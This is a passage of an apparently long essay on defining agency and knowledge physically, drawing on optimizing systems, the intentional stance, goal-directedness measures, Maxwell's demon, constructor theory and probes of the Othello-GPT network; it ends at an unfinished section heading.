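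Some optimizing systems look more like agents than others. A barrier can stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley, but a robot programmed to get the ball there can lift it over. A tiny change to the robot's memory can make it carry the ball to the top instead. A tree can recover from losing its whole trunk, but no separate part of it does the optimizing, and we would have to alter the genes in all its cells to make it grow leaves of a different shape.

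### Knowledge and agency in a circle

Flint later conjectured that agents are the optimizing systems that accumulate knowledge. This resembles a proposal by a reviewer of his 2020 essay that agency is optimization plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The conjecture is plausible, but it may include trees, which Flint doesn't count as agents. Many trees keep track of how much cold weather they have had before they open their buds.

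The conjecture becomes circular if we also define knowledge as what agents accumulate. Philosophers have a standard way out of such circles, which David Lewis developed from an idea of Frank Ramsey's. We write down a theory T that uses both of the unfamiliar words and otherwise only words we already understand. We then replace the unfamiliar words with variables, K and A, and define knowledge and agency as the one pair of things for which

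T(K, A) is true.

Lewis compares this to a detective who tells a story about three conspirators, X, Y and Z. The detective says what they did to each other and to the victim, but not who they are. If the story fits only one trio of people, his listeners can work out whom he means.

The two circular definitions are too weak to single out knowledge. Trees and wood also fit them quite well, since a tree is an optimizing system that accumulates wood, and wood is what trees accumulate. We would have to add claims that connect knowledge to other physical things, perhaps that it depends on the system's surroundings, that it helps the system reach its targets in a wider range of surroundings, and that one system can copy it from another. We would also have to limit what K and A can stand for. If K can be any collection of physical states, however contrived, some pair will probably fit almost any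 theory we write.

Flint's own definition of an optimizing system offers a simpler solution, because it doesn't mention knowledge. We can define optimizing systems first and treat their target configurations as their goals. Knowledge is then information that helps an optimizing system reach its targets, and an agent is an optimizing system that accumulates knowledge. The targets would also determine what counts as good performance when we move a go-kart to another track. But this works only if we can identify optimizing systems and their targets in physical terms.

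### Small compared with what?

A target set has to be small compared with the basin, and the comparison depends on what we count. Suppose we count the exact states of a closed system, each giving the position and momentum of every particle. In classical mechanics, a set of these states keeps the same volume as it evolves (Liouville's theorem), so it can never fit into a smaller set. When the ball comes to rest, its energy has spread through the ground as heat, which can happen in an immense number of ways. If we count all of them, the target set is at least as large as the basin.

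Flint says that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because it is moving towards disordered states, which make up nearly all its possible states. If we count the ball's possible states the same way, it is also a weak optimizing system at best. To classify the ball as an optimizing system, as Flint does, we have to track its position and ignore the heat.

We hardly notice choosing which variables to track for a ball, but in a container full of unknown machinery, somebody has to decide. Liouville's theorem doesn't apply to the Game of Life, because different boards can lead to the same next board, but a tester would still need to decide which patterns are targets and which are debris. *Defining optimization*, a statement of a research problem, says that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, though people tend to feel that they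 know one when they see it.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought that goals and beliefs are part of a way of predicting behaviour. We can predict a chess computer's moves by taking the *physical stance* and calculating what its circuits will do, or by taking the *design stance* and assuming that it will work as its makers intended. But it is much easier to take the *intentional stance* and treat it as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour.

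The strategy doesn't help with a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and we can already explain that with Newton's laws.

Dennett didn't conclude that beliefs and desires are imaginary. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argues that a pattern in data is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. His main example is the Game of Life. A small group of cells called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, and anyone who knows this can predict where it will be without applying the rule to each cell. The prediction fails if the glider hits something, but the pattern is still there for anyone to find.

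He also accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same data, each simple in some places and wrong in others. If so, there may be no further fact about which of them has found a person's *real* beliefs. In a later comment, Flint takes the main point of the intentional stance to be that there is no fact of the matter about whether anything, including us, really is an agent. He complains that this doesn't help us decide what to do about dangerous machines.

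Two readers had already applied similar ideas to Flint's series. Charlie Steiner thought we call an unread map knowledge because we expect somebody to be able to read it. He also commented on the opening post that Flint's subject is part of our agent-like model of systems, and that how to apply this model depends on the context and our own perspective. Chris Leong thought that things contain knowledge only relative to a frame, or way of interpreting them. He added that we could look for the *simplest* frame in which a collection of particles represents certain facts, so he didn't think all frames were equally good.

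### The rock and the artifact

Flint asked Leong whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact made to be decoded. Leong's suggestion about simple frames leads to a fairly good answer. He proposed scoring an object by comparing how much it lets us predict with the length of the shortest program that decodes it. Suppose a 10,000-bit decoder lets us predict a million bits of observations from the artifact, giving it a score of 100. We could "read" the same facts from the rock only with a codebook that already contains them. That codebook would be about a million bits long, so the rock would score about 1.

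The length of a program also depends on the programming language an observer chooses, but this effect is limited because we can run a program from one language in another by adding a translator. If the translator is 5,000 bits long, changing the language can lengthen the artifact's decoder to at most 15,000 bits and shorten the rock's to no less than about 995,000. An observer could erase the difference only by choosing a language that already contained the facts.

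Flint's artifact differs objectively from an ordinary rock, at least in degree. Ordinary rocks also contain information, since geologists have worked out the age of the solar system from meteorites. But a short decoder gets much less information from a meteorite than it would from the artifact.

Flint wasn't satisfied, because he wanted to know what gives an agent power over its environment when it receives a description of the laws of physics but not when it receives a random string. Leong's score can distinguish these, since a random string doesn't predict anything else. But a million bits about how dust settles score the same as a million bits about how stars work. Leong was willing to give more points to more important facts, but then the score depends on somebody's goals.

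We could instead say that the artifact differs from the rock because someone made it to be understood. Flint later objected that if what a thing refers to depends on what its designer intended, we have to look into the designer's mind, and then into whatever shaped the concepts in that mind. Natural selection might end this regress, but the tester would need to know much more about the artifact's history than she could learn by examining it.

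### Reading anything into anything

Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out how much we can read into an object if nothing limits how we interpret its states. Suppose a traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green. Meanwhile, the atoms in a rock pass through four microscopic states, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we let states 1 and 4 stand for green, 2 for amber and 3 for red, the rock has gone through the traffic light's program. Putnam argued that every ordinary object carries out every simple program in this sense. Searle remarked that the wall behind him was probably running a word processor. We could also let the rock's states stand for desires or beliefs, such as wanting rain or believing that it is Tuesday.

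One reply is that this codebook fits only what the rock actually did. A real traffic light would have turned red if a pedestrian had pressed the button, but nothing we could press on the rock would reliably produce the state that stands for red. The philosopher David Chalmers and others have therefore argued that a codebook must also be right about what *would* have happened in other circumstances.

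That rules out many silly programs, but it still allows silly goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, and who tries to interpret it as if it believed it was in a certain environment and was doing its best to bring about some event there. They prove that such an interpretation exists for every system. The interpretation may be trivial, because if the event is impossible, nothing the system could do would make it more likely.

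They also prove that we can interpret a system in a way that makes its behaviour the only optimal behaviour if and only if the system is deterministic. For a deterministic system, the goal can be roughly to do exactly what the system does. But suppose a system sometimes turns left and sometimes turns right in the same circumstances. If its behaviour is optimal, both turns must be equally good, so a system that always turned left would do just as well.

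This is awkward for Flint, because the Game of Life is deterministic. If we draw a boundary around any patch of the grid and treat the cells on either side as its inputs and outputs, some set of goals and beliefs fits the patch's behaviour and no other behaviour. The theorem doesn't imply that all these descriptions are equally useful, but we need some further principle to exclude the useless ones.

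### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. If the system is a device, it follows rules such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". If it is an agent, it is trying, perhaps imperfectly, to reach some goal. They average over many possible devices to find the probability D that a device would have behaved this way, and over possible agents to find the corresponding probability G. If both explanations were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

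P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The devices respond only to the triangle's last move and the square in front of it, while the agents want to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, its behaviour is over 250 million times as probable for a device as for an agent. When it goes straight to the magenta balloon, its behaviour is about 940 times as probable for an agent, so the probability that it is an agent is about 99.9%. Even when it takes 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, it is still much more likely to be an agent than a device.

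Whether a triangle counts as an agent or a device depends heavily on which goals the model includes. A triangle whose goal is to run in circles has to be classified as a device, because the model doesn't include that goal. In another test, the triangle heads for one balloon and then switches to another. It is almost certainly an agent if the model lets agents change goals, but looks more like a device if it doesn't.

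Orseau and colleagues also consider including every possible computer program among the devices, so that the observer doesn't have to choose a list. But some of those programs can interpret any agent, so describing a system as an agent rather than a device can shorten the description by only a limited amount. If they penalise programs for the time they take, everything may instead look like an agent, because the method doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning. They suggest giving the agents a handicap to counter this. They call their definition relative, and say that the probability reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

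### Would it do something else?

A system's actual behaviour can wrongly suggest that it has a goal. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it wouldn't adapt if we widened the pipe.

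In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of only 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. Now suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Trying to go right now works with a probability of only 0.3, so a mouse that wants the cheese should start trying to go left. If it does, and if it also switches sides when we move the cheese, we have good evidence that the cheese is its goal.

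The test seems to depend on what the mouse knows, because the mouse will change its behaviour only if it is aware that the ice has changed. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by repeating the experiment many times with the new ice, so that the mouse can learn from what happens. The tester can then compare what the mouse does before and after the change without first deciding what it knows.

A thermostat fails the test because, if we replace its heater with a cooler, it still switches the device on when the room is cold. If its designers had known about the cooler, they would have made a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that most reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, are agents only if we include the training process. A trained system that can no longer learn would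 usually fail by itself. This is a reasonable view of where the thermostat's goal comes from, but it makes the answer depend on where we draw the system's boundary.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n possible actions, the score is

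max over β of E[ log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/n) ].

Here π_β is the predicted behaviour of a system that pursues the goal with competence β and is otherwise as random as possible. If β is zero, the system acts at random, and if β is very large, it always takes the best action. The score uses the value of β that gives the best predictions.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is an 80% chance that it will go towards the cheese, so the score is

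0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log ½ ≈ 0.19,

using natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues say that one could easily give such a mouse a negative score instead.

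The measure has some properties that don't depend on the observer. A system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, and the score doesn't change if we measure success in different units. If we don't know the goal, we can search for the one that gives the highest score. But MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on which variables we look at. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score if we let its goal be to perform the actions it performs, so we have to look at the effects of its actions instead.

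Even that isn't always enough. Suppose a broken thermostat always heats the room. If we include "make the room hot" among the possible goals, the thermostat gets the same 0.69 as the perfect mouse. Kenton and colleagues' test would exclude the thermostat, because it would keep sending the same signal even if we replaced the heater with a cooler.

A thermostat that works properly gets a different verdict from each method:

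| Method | Verdict on a working thermostat | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | About as easy to describe as a device or as an agent | The possible goals and devices, and how likely each is to begin with |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent unless we include its designers | The variables and the boundary |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The maximum score for keeping the room near the set temperature | The variables, the possible actions and the possible goals |

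Each method measures a different physical feature of the thermostat, so their disagreement doesn't mean that any of them is mistaken.

### Frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency depends on an observer's choices. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of commitments the observer must make first.

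The first condition depends on where we draw the system's boundary. In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, we can sensibly count the stick as part of the person or as part of her surroundings. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in our causal model. The third condition is hard to apply because we can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. We could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Adaptation depends on what we count as a change. A machine that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if we count any change in its output, but not if we count only changes in the rule that links its inputs to its outputs.

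The argument shows that people have to make choices, but its claim that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing. There may be several good places to draw the boundary of a person with a stick, but a boundary that includes part of a passing bus would be a bad one. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames by how well they help us predict or explain a system. They say that their argument is purely philosophical so far, and that they don't yet have a precise definition of a frame.

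Later work also makes agency relative to a description. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to several stated choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. It denies that this makes agency an arbitrary effect of the observer, because the choices help specify the level of description. It also compares systems only under the same choices. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) addresses how a system could follow its own laws at a coarse-grained level without violating the physical laws that govern its parts. If some systems do have such laws, that would be a reason to prefer one level of description to another.

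### Is agency like velocity?

Some physical quantities depend on a frame of reference. A train passenger has a velocity of zero relative to the train and perhaps 30 metres per second relative to the platform. Neither figure is more correct than the other, but velocity is still an objective physical quantity. If agency depends on a frame in the same way, it could be physical too.

The comparison is right that the mouse's score of 0.19 is a physical fact once we have specified a boundary, a set of variables and a list of possible goals. Someone who disputes this score is mistaken, even if she would have preferred a different list.

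But for velocity, physicists can specify a frame by pointing to a train, and they have a rule for converting between frames. At everyday speeds, if the train moves at u relative to the platform, something moving at v relative to the platform moves at v − u relative to the train. Some facts are also the same in every frame, such as whether two trains collide. Abel and colleagues have no general rule for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another, and nobody has shown which facts about agency, if any, hold in all reasonable frames.

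Some partial substitutes exist. The translator between programming languages limits how far two observers can disagree about how simple an interpretation is, and MacDermott and colleagues' score stays the same when we change the units used to measure success. But these results cover only some of the choices, and none determines which goals to put on the list. Velocity is therefore a good model for what a theory of agency might achieve, but current theories have not achieved it yet.

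The claim that knowledge is accumulating in Flint's container may be incomplete, like the claim that a ship is moving at 30 metres per second when we aren't told relative to what. The claimant would have to add a boundary, a level of description and a goal before anyone could test the claim by looking for information that serves that goal. Flint could test a robot vacuum cleaner for information that serves goals that concern him, such as manipulating the people in the house. He would choose the goals according to his interests, but whether the machine held information that could serve them would be a physical fact.

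## Does physics itself already rely on what an agent knows or can do?

So far, this report has contrasted agents with physics, treating physics as particles and laws that are the same whoever is watching. Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, fits this picture less well. Under its second law, no machine can go through a cycle whose only effect is to turn heat from its surroundings into work. Soon after physicists found this law, James Clerk Maxwell suggested that it depends partly on what we know and can do.

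In an 1867 letter quoted in *Maxwell's Demon* (Kastner, 2026), Maxwell imagined a tiny being at a hole between two vessels of gas. The being lets only slow molecules pass from the hot vessel to the cold one, and only fast molecules the other way. The hot gas gets hotter and the cold gas colder, although nobody has done any work. Maxwell added that we can't do this ourselves, "not being clever enough". If he was right, a basic law of physics depends on what somebody knows and can do.

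### One molecule, one bit

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced Maxwell's demon, as people came to call the being, to a case simple enough to calculate. Parrondo (2023), in *Thermodynamics of Information*, describes the cycle:

1. A single molecule flies around a box whose walls are at temperature T.
2. The demon slides a partition into the middle and finds out which half the molecule is in.
3. The demon lets the molecule push the partition, which now acts as a piston, into the empty half.
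4. When the molecule has the whole box again, the demon takes the piston out.

A gas of one molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the most work the demon can get is

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from half the box to the whole box, = kT ln 2.

At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which the molecule takes from the walls as heat. Experimenters have built versions of the engine with single electrons and with small particles held in place by light.

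The demon needs the information. *The Hot Bit I* (2013) points out that a demon with no idea which side the molecule is on can't expect to get any work at all. Partial information has partial value. Suppose the demon relies on a camera that is wrong one time in ten, which has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the molecule's position. It would be a mistake to let the piston go all the way, because if the molecule is on the other side, the piston would have to squash it into no space at all. The best plan is to stop when the side the camera favours fills 90% of the box. The demon then gains kT ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59 kT, when the camera is right, and loses kT ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.61 kT, when it is wrong. The average is

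0.9 × 0.59 kT − 0.1 × 1.61 kT ≈ 0.37 kT ≈ 0.53 kT ln 2,

so each bit of mutual information is worth kT ln 2. A demon that trusted the camera too much and stopped at 99.9% would gain almost nothing.

A correlation is therefore a physical resource, like a charged battery. But the engine doesn't have to understand anything, since a lever connecting the camera's memory cell to the piston would do the demon's job. The engine also extracts the same amount of work from every bit, whether the bit concerns a chemical reaction or how dust has settled on a bench.

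The engine seems to break the second law, because it turns heat into work and then starts again. Szilard thought that the measurement must use up the gain. In 1961 Rolf Landauer pointed instead to the demon's memory, which still holds "left" or "right" at the end of the cycle and must be reset before the next measurement. Landauer's principle is that erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which ends up as heat. This minimum exactly cancels the work the engine produced.

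Physicists still argue about whether the energy is needed for measurement or for erasure. *What did Erwin Mean?* (2015) describes Szilard engines in which measurement requires substantial energy and erasure requires none. *Maxwell's Demon, Szilard Engine and Landauer Principle* (2019) reports a more general result by Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda, which sets a minimum for the total energy the two steps require. In either case, a machine must use energy to keep a limited memory up to date with a changing world.

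### No knowledge without evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, drew a conclusion about knowledge from this physics in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008). His argument relies on Liouville's theorem, which implies that the laws of physics never turn a set of exact states into a smaller set.

Suppose a demon's memory and a gas each have four possible states. If they are unrelated, the pair could be in any of 16 states, but if the memory always matches the gas, the pair has only 4. No physical process can reduce the 16 to 4 unless something else gains possible states to compensate. Yudkowsky concludes that one thing can't gain mutual information with another without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work. He says that if blind faith reliably revealed the speeds of molecules, you could use it to turn warm water into electricity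 and ice cubes.

Knowledge requires interaction, as long as we include indirect interaction. A newspaper reader can learn about people she has never met, but only because something connects them to the page. The claim that knowledge requires work needs more qualification. If the memory starts out blank, the gas and memory together have only 4 possible states, one for each state of the gas, and copying the gas's state into the memory turns these into the 4 states in which the two match. Liouville's theorem allows this, and *The physics of forgetting* says that copying ordinary information needn't waste any energy. The work is needed to supply the blank memory. Yudkowsky calls this distinction a matter of words and perspective, which is fair for a complete cycle but not for each step.

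Conway's Game of Life helps to separate the interaction requirement from the energy requirement. Liouville's theorem doesn't apply there, and the grid has nothing like energy or heat. But two patches with unrelated starting states can't come to match more closely than chance allows unless something passes between them or reaches both. If knowledge can accumulate on a Game of Life board, as Flint assumes in the challenge, then its definition should include interaction but not the energy that knowledge requires in our universe.

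Yudkowsky also sets aside knowledge of logical truths, which a Szilard engine cannot use to extract work. Someone who works out that 7,387 is 83 times 89 gains no mutual information with anything outside her head.

Flint calls Yudkowsky's essay a significant inspiration for his series and accepts its conclusion, which he restates as the claim that information is necessary for knowledge. But he argues that information isn't sufficient. His counterexamples support this, since the light that marks a computer's casing meets both of Yudkowsky's conditions.

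### Paying for nostalgia

If physics charges for information, perhaps it charges more for the useless kind. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, found a result of this sort. They consider a system at a fixed temperature, such as a molecule in a cell, that responds to a changing signal but doesn't affect it. Its *memory* is the mutual information between its present state and the present signal. Its *predictive power* is the mutual information between its present state and the next signal. When the signal changes, the work irretrievably lost is, on average,

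W_lost = kT × (memory − predictive power),

with information in natural units, in which one bit is ln 2. Still and colleagues call the difference "nostalgia".

Suppose a molecular switch has settled into the position that matches a chemical signal, which is either high or low, so its memory is 1 bit. If the signal is equally likely to be high or low at the next step regardless of its current value, the switch has no predictive power and wastes kT ln 2 of energy. If the signal stays the same nine times out of ten, the switch has 0.53 bits of predictive power and wastes about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules on the other 0.47 bits. If the signal always stays the same, or always alternates, the switch wastes no energy.

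This distinction between useful and useless information is physical and doesn't mention what anybody wants, as Flint requires, but even a rock lying in the sun easily meets the standard for useful information. Its warmth indicates that the sun is shining now and will probably still be shining in a minute. A system with no memory does even better, because it stores no useless information about the past. Still and colleagues recognise this, and claim only that a system that *must* have some memory has to be predictive to waste as little energy as possible.

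The formula also covers only what the present state reveals about the signal's present and next values. It leaves out the years of old images on Flint's data recorder and a historian's knowledge of Rome.

Saved energy is a poor sign of knowledge, even though wasted energy is a sign of useless memory in some systems. Good predictors waste less, and Still and colleagues suggest that efficiency helps organisms compete, pointing to molecular machines that work at close to 100% efficiency. But the saving per bit is small. A cell gets about 500 millielectronvolts from each molecule of its fuel, ATP, and one bit of nostalgia wastes about 17 millielectronvolts. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, also used simple models to show that nostalgia accounts for all the waste only when the signal changes very slowly. Outside biology, the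 tendency may even be towards more waste. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) sets Still and colleagues' result beside an argument that driven matter, other things being equal, tends to end up in states whose history involved more dissipation.

### Is entropy about us?

In the same essay, Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that a glass of hot water would really become colder if someone told you the exact position and speed of every molecule in it, because you could then extract its heat as work. A thermometer in the glass would still give the same reading, so "colder" is a stretch. But you could use the water in ways other people couldn't, and thermodynamics is largely about what one can do with heat.

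In an old puzzle about mixing gases, whether an engineer loses useful work depends on what the engineer knows and can do. A box contains half a mole of one gas on the left of a partition and half a mole of another on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. If we remove the partition, the gases mix. An engineer with a membrane that lets only one of the gases through could have used the mixing to lift a weight, gaining up to about 1,700 joules at room temperature, so for her, removing the partition wasted that work. An engineer who has no such membrane and can't tell the gases apart has lost nothing he could have used. His calculations show no rise in entropy, and they will never give him a wrong prediction.

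Maxwell thought this was true in general. He wrote that the idea of dissipated energy would never occur to a being who could follow every molecule and catch it at the right moment, nor to one who couldn't use energy at all. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold has defended a modern version of this view, in which thermodynamic concepts are relative to agents' means of manipulating things. David Wallace similarly presents thermodynamics as a control theory, a theory of what someone with a given set of operations can make a system do.

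The mathematics gives them some support. By Liouville's theorem, the entropy of a fully detailed description of a classical system and its surroundings never changes. Parrondo derives a second law by specifying that an outside observer can't access the correlations between the system and its surroundings, or anything about the surroundings except their average energy. The rise in entropy is then exactly the information that these two restrictions hide.

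Kastner thinks that this whole approach relies on a mistake about probability. In classical physics every molecule has a definite path, so probabilities can only express ignorance, and a demon is just an observer who isn't ignorant. She argues that quantum physics makes the probabilities objective, because systems jump between states at random, and a jump from state A to state B is as likely as a jump from B to A. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B of 0.1, more probability flows from A to B than flows back, so the entropy rises regardless of what any observer knows. She also argues that, because of the uncertainty principle, the demon's measurements create at least as much entropy as it could remove by using them.

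Kastner's account would make the second law independent of observers, but it relies on a disputed reading of quantum theory. In *Tests of constructor theory*, for example, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) regard quantum theory as deterministic, with probabilities that emerge only at a higher level. Kastner's argument also concerns why entropy rises, and it does not remove the difference between the engineer with a membrane and the engineer without one.

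If Maxwell, Myrvold and Wallace are right, thermodynamics already defines usable energy relative to a given set of operations, and a definition of knowledge relative to what some system can do would be just as physical. If Kastner is right, thermodynamics offers no such precedent, and Flint could reasonably insist on a definition that refers only to the world.

Even on Maxwell's view, the agent is minimal. We can replace the engineer with a list of operations ("this membrane, that piston") and some information on which the choice between them may depend. She needs no beliefs, and her reason for wanting the weight lifted doesn't matter. Thermodynamics can describe what somebody could do with what she has, which is a large part of Flint's idea of information ready for action. But it doesn't specify which results would count as success, the part of agency that has caused most of the difficulty.

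### Information that keeps itself in existence

The physicists David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto want physics to describe what can be done without referring to anyone who does it. Their constructor theory states laws in terms of *tasks*, which are transformations of physical systems. A *constructor* is anything that performs a task and remains able to perform it again, roughly as a catalyst does. A task is possible if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it. Marletto and colleagues state the second law of thermodynamics as the claim that some tasks, such as heating water by stirring it, are possible by mechanical means alone, while the reverse tasks are not. They claim that this version needs no coarse-graining or observer.

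*Constructor Theory of Life* (Marletto, 2014) defines information in the same terms. A set of states can carry information if it is possible to copy each state and to change any state into any other. Knowledge is then information that can act as a constructor and cause itself to remain in physical form. *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) adds that knowledge does this "in a suitable environment", and adopts Karl Popper's idea that knowledge needs no knowing subject.

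Deutsch illustrates this with the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians preserved as a monument by replacing each plank as it decayed. Over the centuries all the planks change, the scroll with the plans wears out, and generations of Athenians die, but the plans survive, along with the ideas that motivate each generation to continue the work. This information keeps the ship in repair and itself in existence, so Deutsch counts it as knowledge.

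The definition suits a gene very well, because a gene helps to build a cell that copies the gene. Marletto argues that anything that keeps making complicated things accurately needs something similar, unless the laws of physics already contain the design. A car factory's machines wear out, so the factory must hold a recipe that it can copy piece by piece while correcting errors. The pieces must have distinct values, like the four bases of DNA, because on a continuous scale a slightly wrong value would look like another correct one.

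Here the information itself has to last, whereas the viability measure requires the thing that holds it to last. This accounts for the guided missile and the salmon, because a guidance program that works gets copied into the next missile, and the salmon's genes survive in its young. The traces of human affairs on a rock in orbit may last for millions of years, but they don't count as knowledge because they do nothing to preserve themselves.

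A textbook counts as knowledge if its environment contains people who read it, find it useful and print more copies. Constructor theory can describe these people without appealing to agency, as constructors that follow a program, just as it describes the cell machinery that reads a gene. The greater difficulty is defining a "suitable" environment. For any string of nonsense, the laws of physics allow a machine that copies that string and destroys all others. If such a machine counted as a suitable environment, every string would be knowledge. The definition therefore needs a criterion for which environments are suitable, and constructor theory doesn't yet provide one.

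Successful falsehoods are a harder test. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain may survive for decades, while a true and careful book goes out of print. Continuations' blog post *Knowledge* accepts this consequence in its reading of Deutsch, which defines knowledge as whatever information people continue to reproduce. By this definition, the discredited theory of the aether, which physicists once thought carried light, is still knowledge because we still teach it. A truth stopped being knowledge if its only copy burned in the Library of Alexandria.

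Deutsch has better replies. He mentions surviving criticism and testing as well as noise, although a falsehood may survive easily where nobody criticises it. One could also say that the chain letter embodies knowledge of how to frighten people into copying it, but none about luck. This is sensible, and it fits genes, which embody know-how without stating anything. But the definition then covers knowing *how* to bring something about and leaves out the ordinary sense of knowing *that* something is so, which requires truth.

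Whether the unused map of the coast counts as knowledge depends on how we read "tends to". The map is on a sinking ship and never causes anyone to preserve it. But if the ship had reached port, chart-makers would have copied the map *because* it was accurate, so it can count as knowledge in the way that an unbroken glass counts as fragile. This reading doesn't help with the man who counts 212 ceiling tiles at the dentist's. He knows the number, but hardly any realistic environment would preserve it.

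Some lifeless things may contain knowledge, in the sense of information that promotes its own survival. Sodium chlorate forms left-handed and right-handed crystals, and a seed of either kind in a suitable solution tends to produce more of the same. The seed's handedness looks like one bit of such information. Marletto mentions crystals as crude replicators, too simple to need the kind of explanation that a bacterium needs. This suggests that knowledge comes in degrees and that crystals have almost none.

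Nobody yet knows how to measure those degrees. Marletto and colleagues say that the theory of knowledge is still under development, but they propose an experiment. Researchers would expose living or artificial self-maintaining systems to heat, radiation or chemical disturbance, and check whether those that deteriorate least contain the most knowledge. They suggest substitute measures of knowledge, such as a system's capacity to correct errors or the amount of information needed to reproduce its repair processes. A system that corrects more errors will deteriorate less, so with these substitutes the experiment could give the predicted result even if constructor theory were wrong about what knowledge is.

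## Can a neural network's knowledge be read from its internal state alone?

Flint hoped to find out what a machine knows by examining its internals instead of asking it. A trained neural network is a fair test of this approach. It is a program with many adjustable values, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. Each input passes through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record and change any of these numbers and restart the network from the same state as often as they like, as Flint's tester can with a Game of Life board. If knowledge were visible in a system's low-level state, they should be able to find it here.

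The numbers aren't labeled, though. To look for a particular fact, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small program that predicts the fact from the activations. They record the activations for many inputs whose answers they already know, train the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A probe is therefore a limited reader, like those in Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information.

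### The Othello board

The best-known case uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. It has the same basic design as the language models behind chatbots but is small, with 25.3 million weights according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). Its only input is a list of moves, such as D6, and its only task is to predict a legal next move. The training data contained no rules and no pictures of the board.

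After training, the network's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It hadn't simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move, then tested it on games that did. Its first choice was illegal 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than probes of a network with random weights. But a slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, misclassified only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the random network.

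Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. No weighted sum of these two facts, whose disc it is and whose turn it is, gives the right colour in all four cases. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right about 99.6% of squares. Someone who had tried only linear probes for colour would have wrongly concluded that the network had no accurate representation of the board.

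The finding holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without supervision.

### Did the network do the work?

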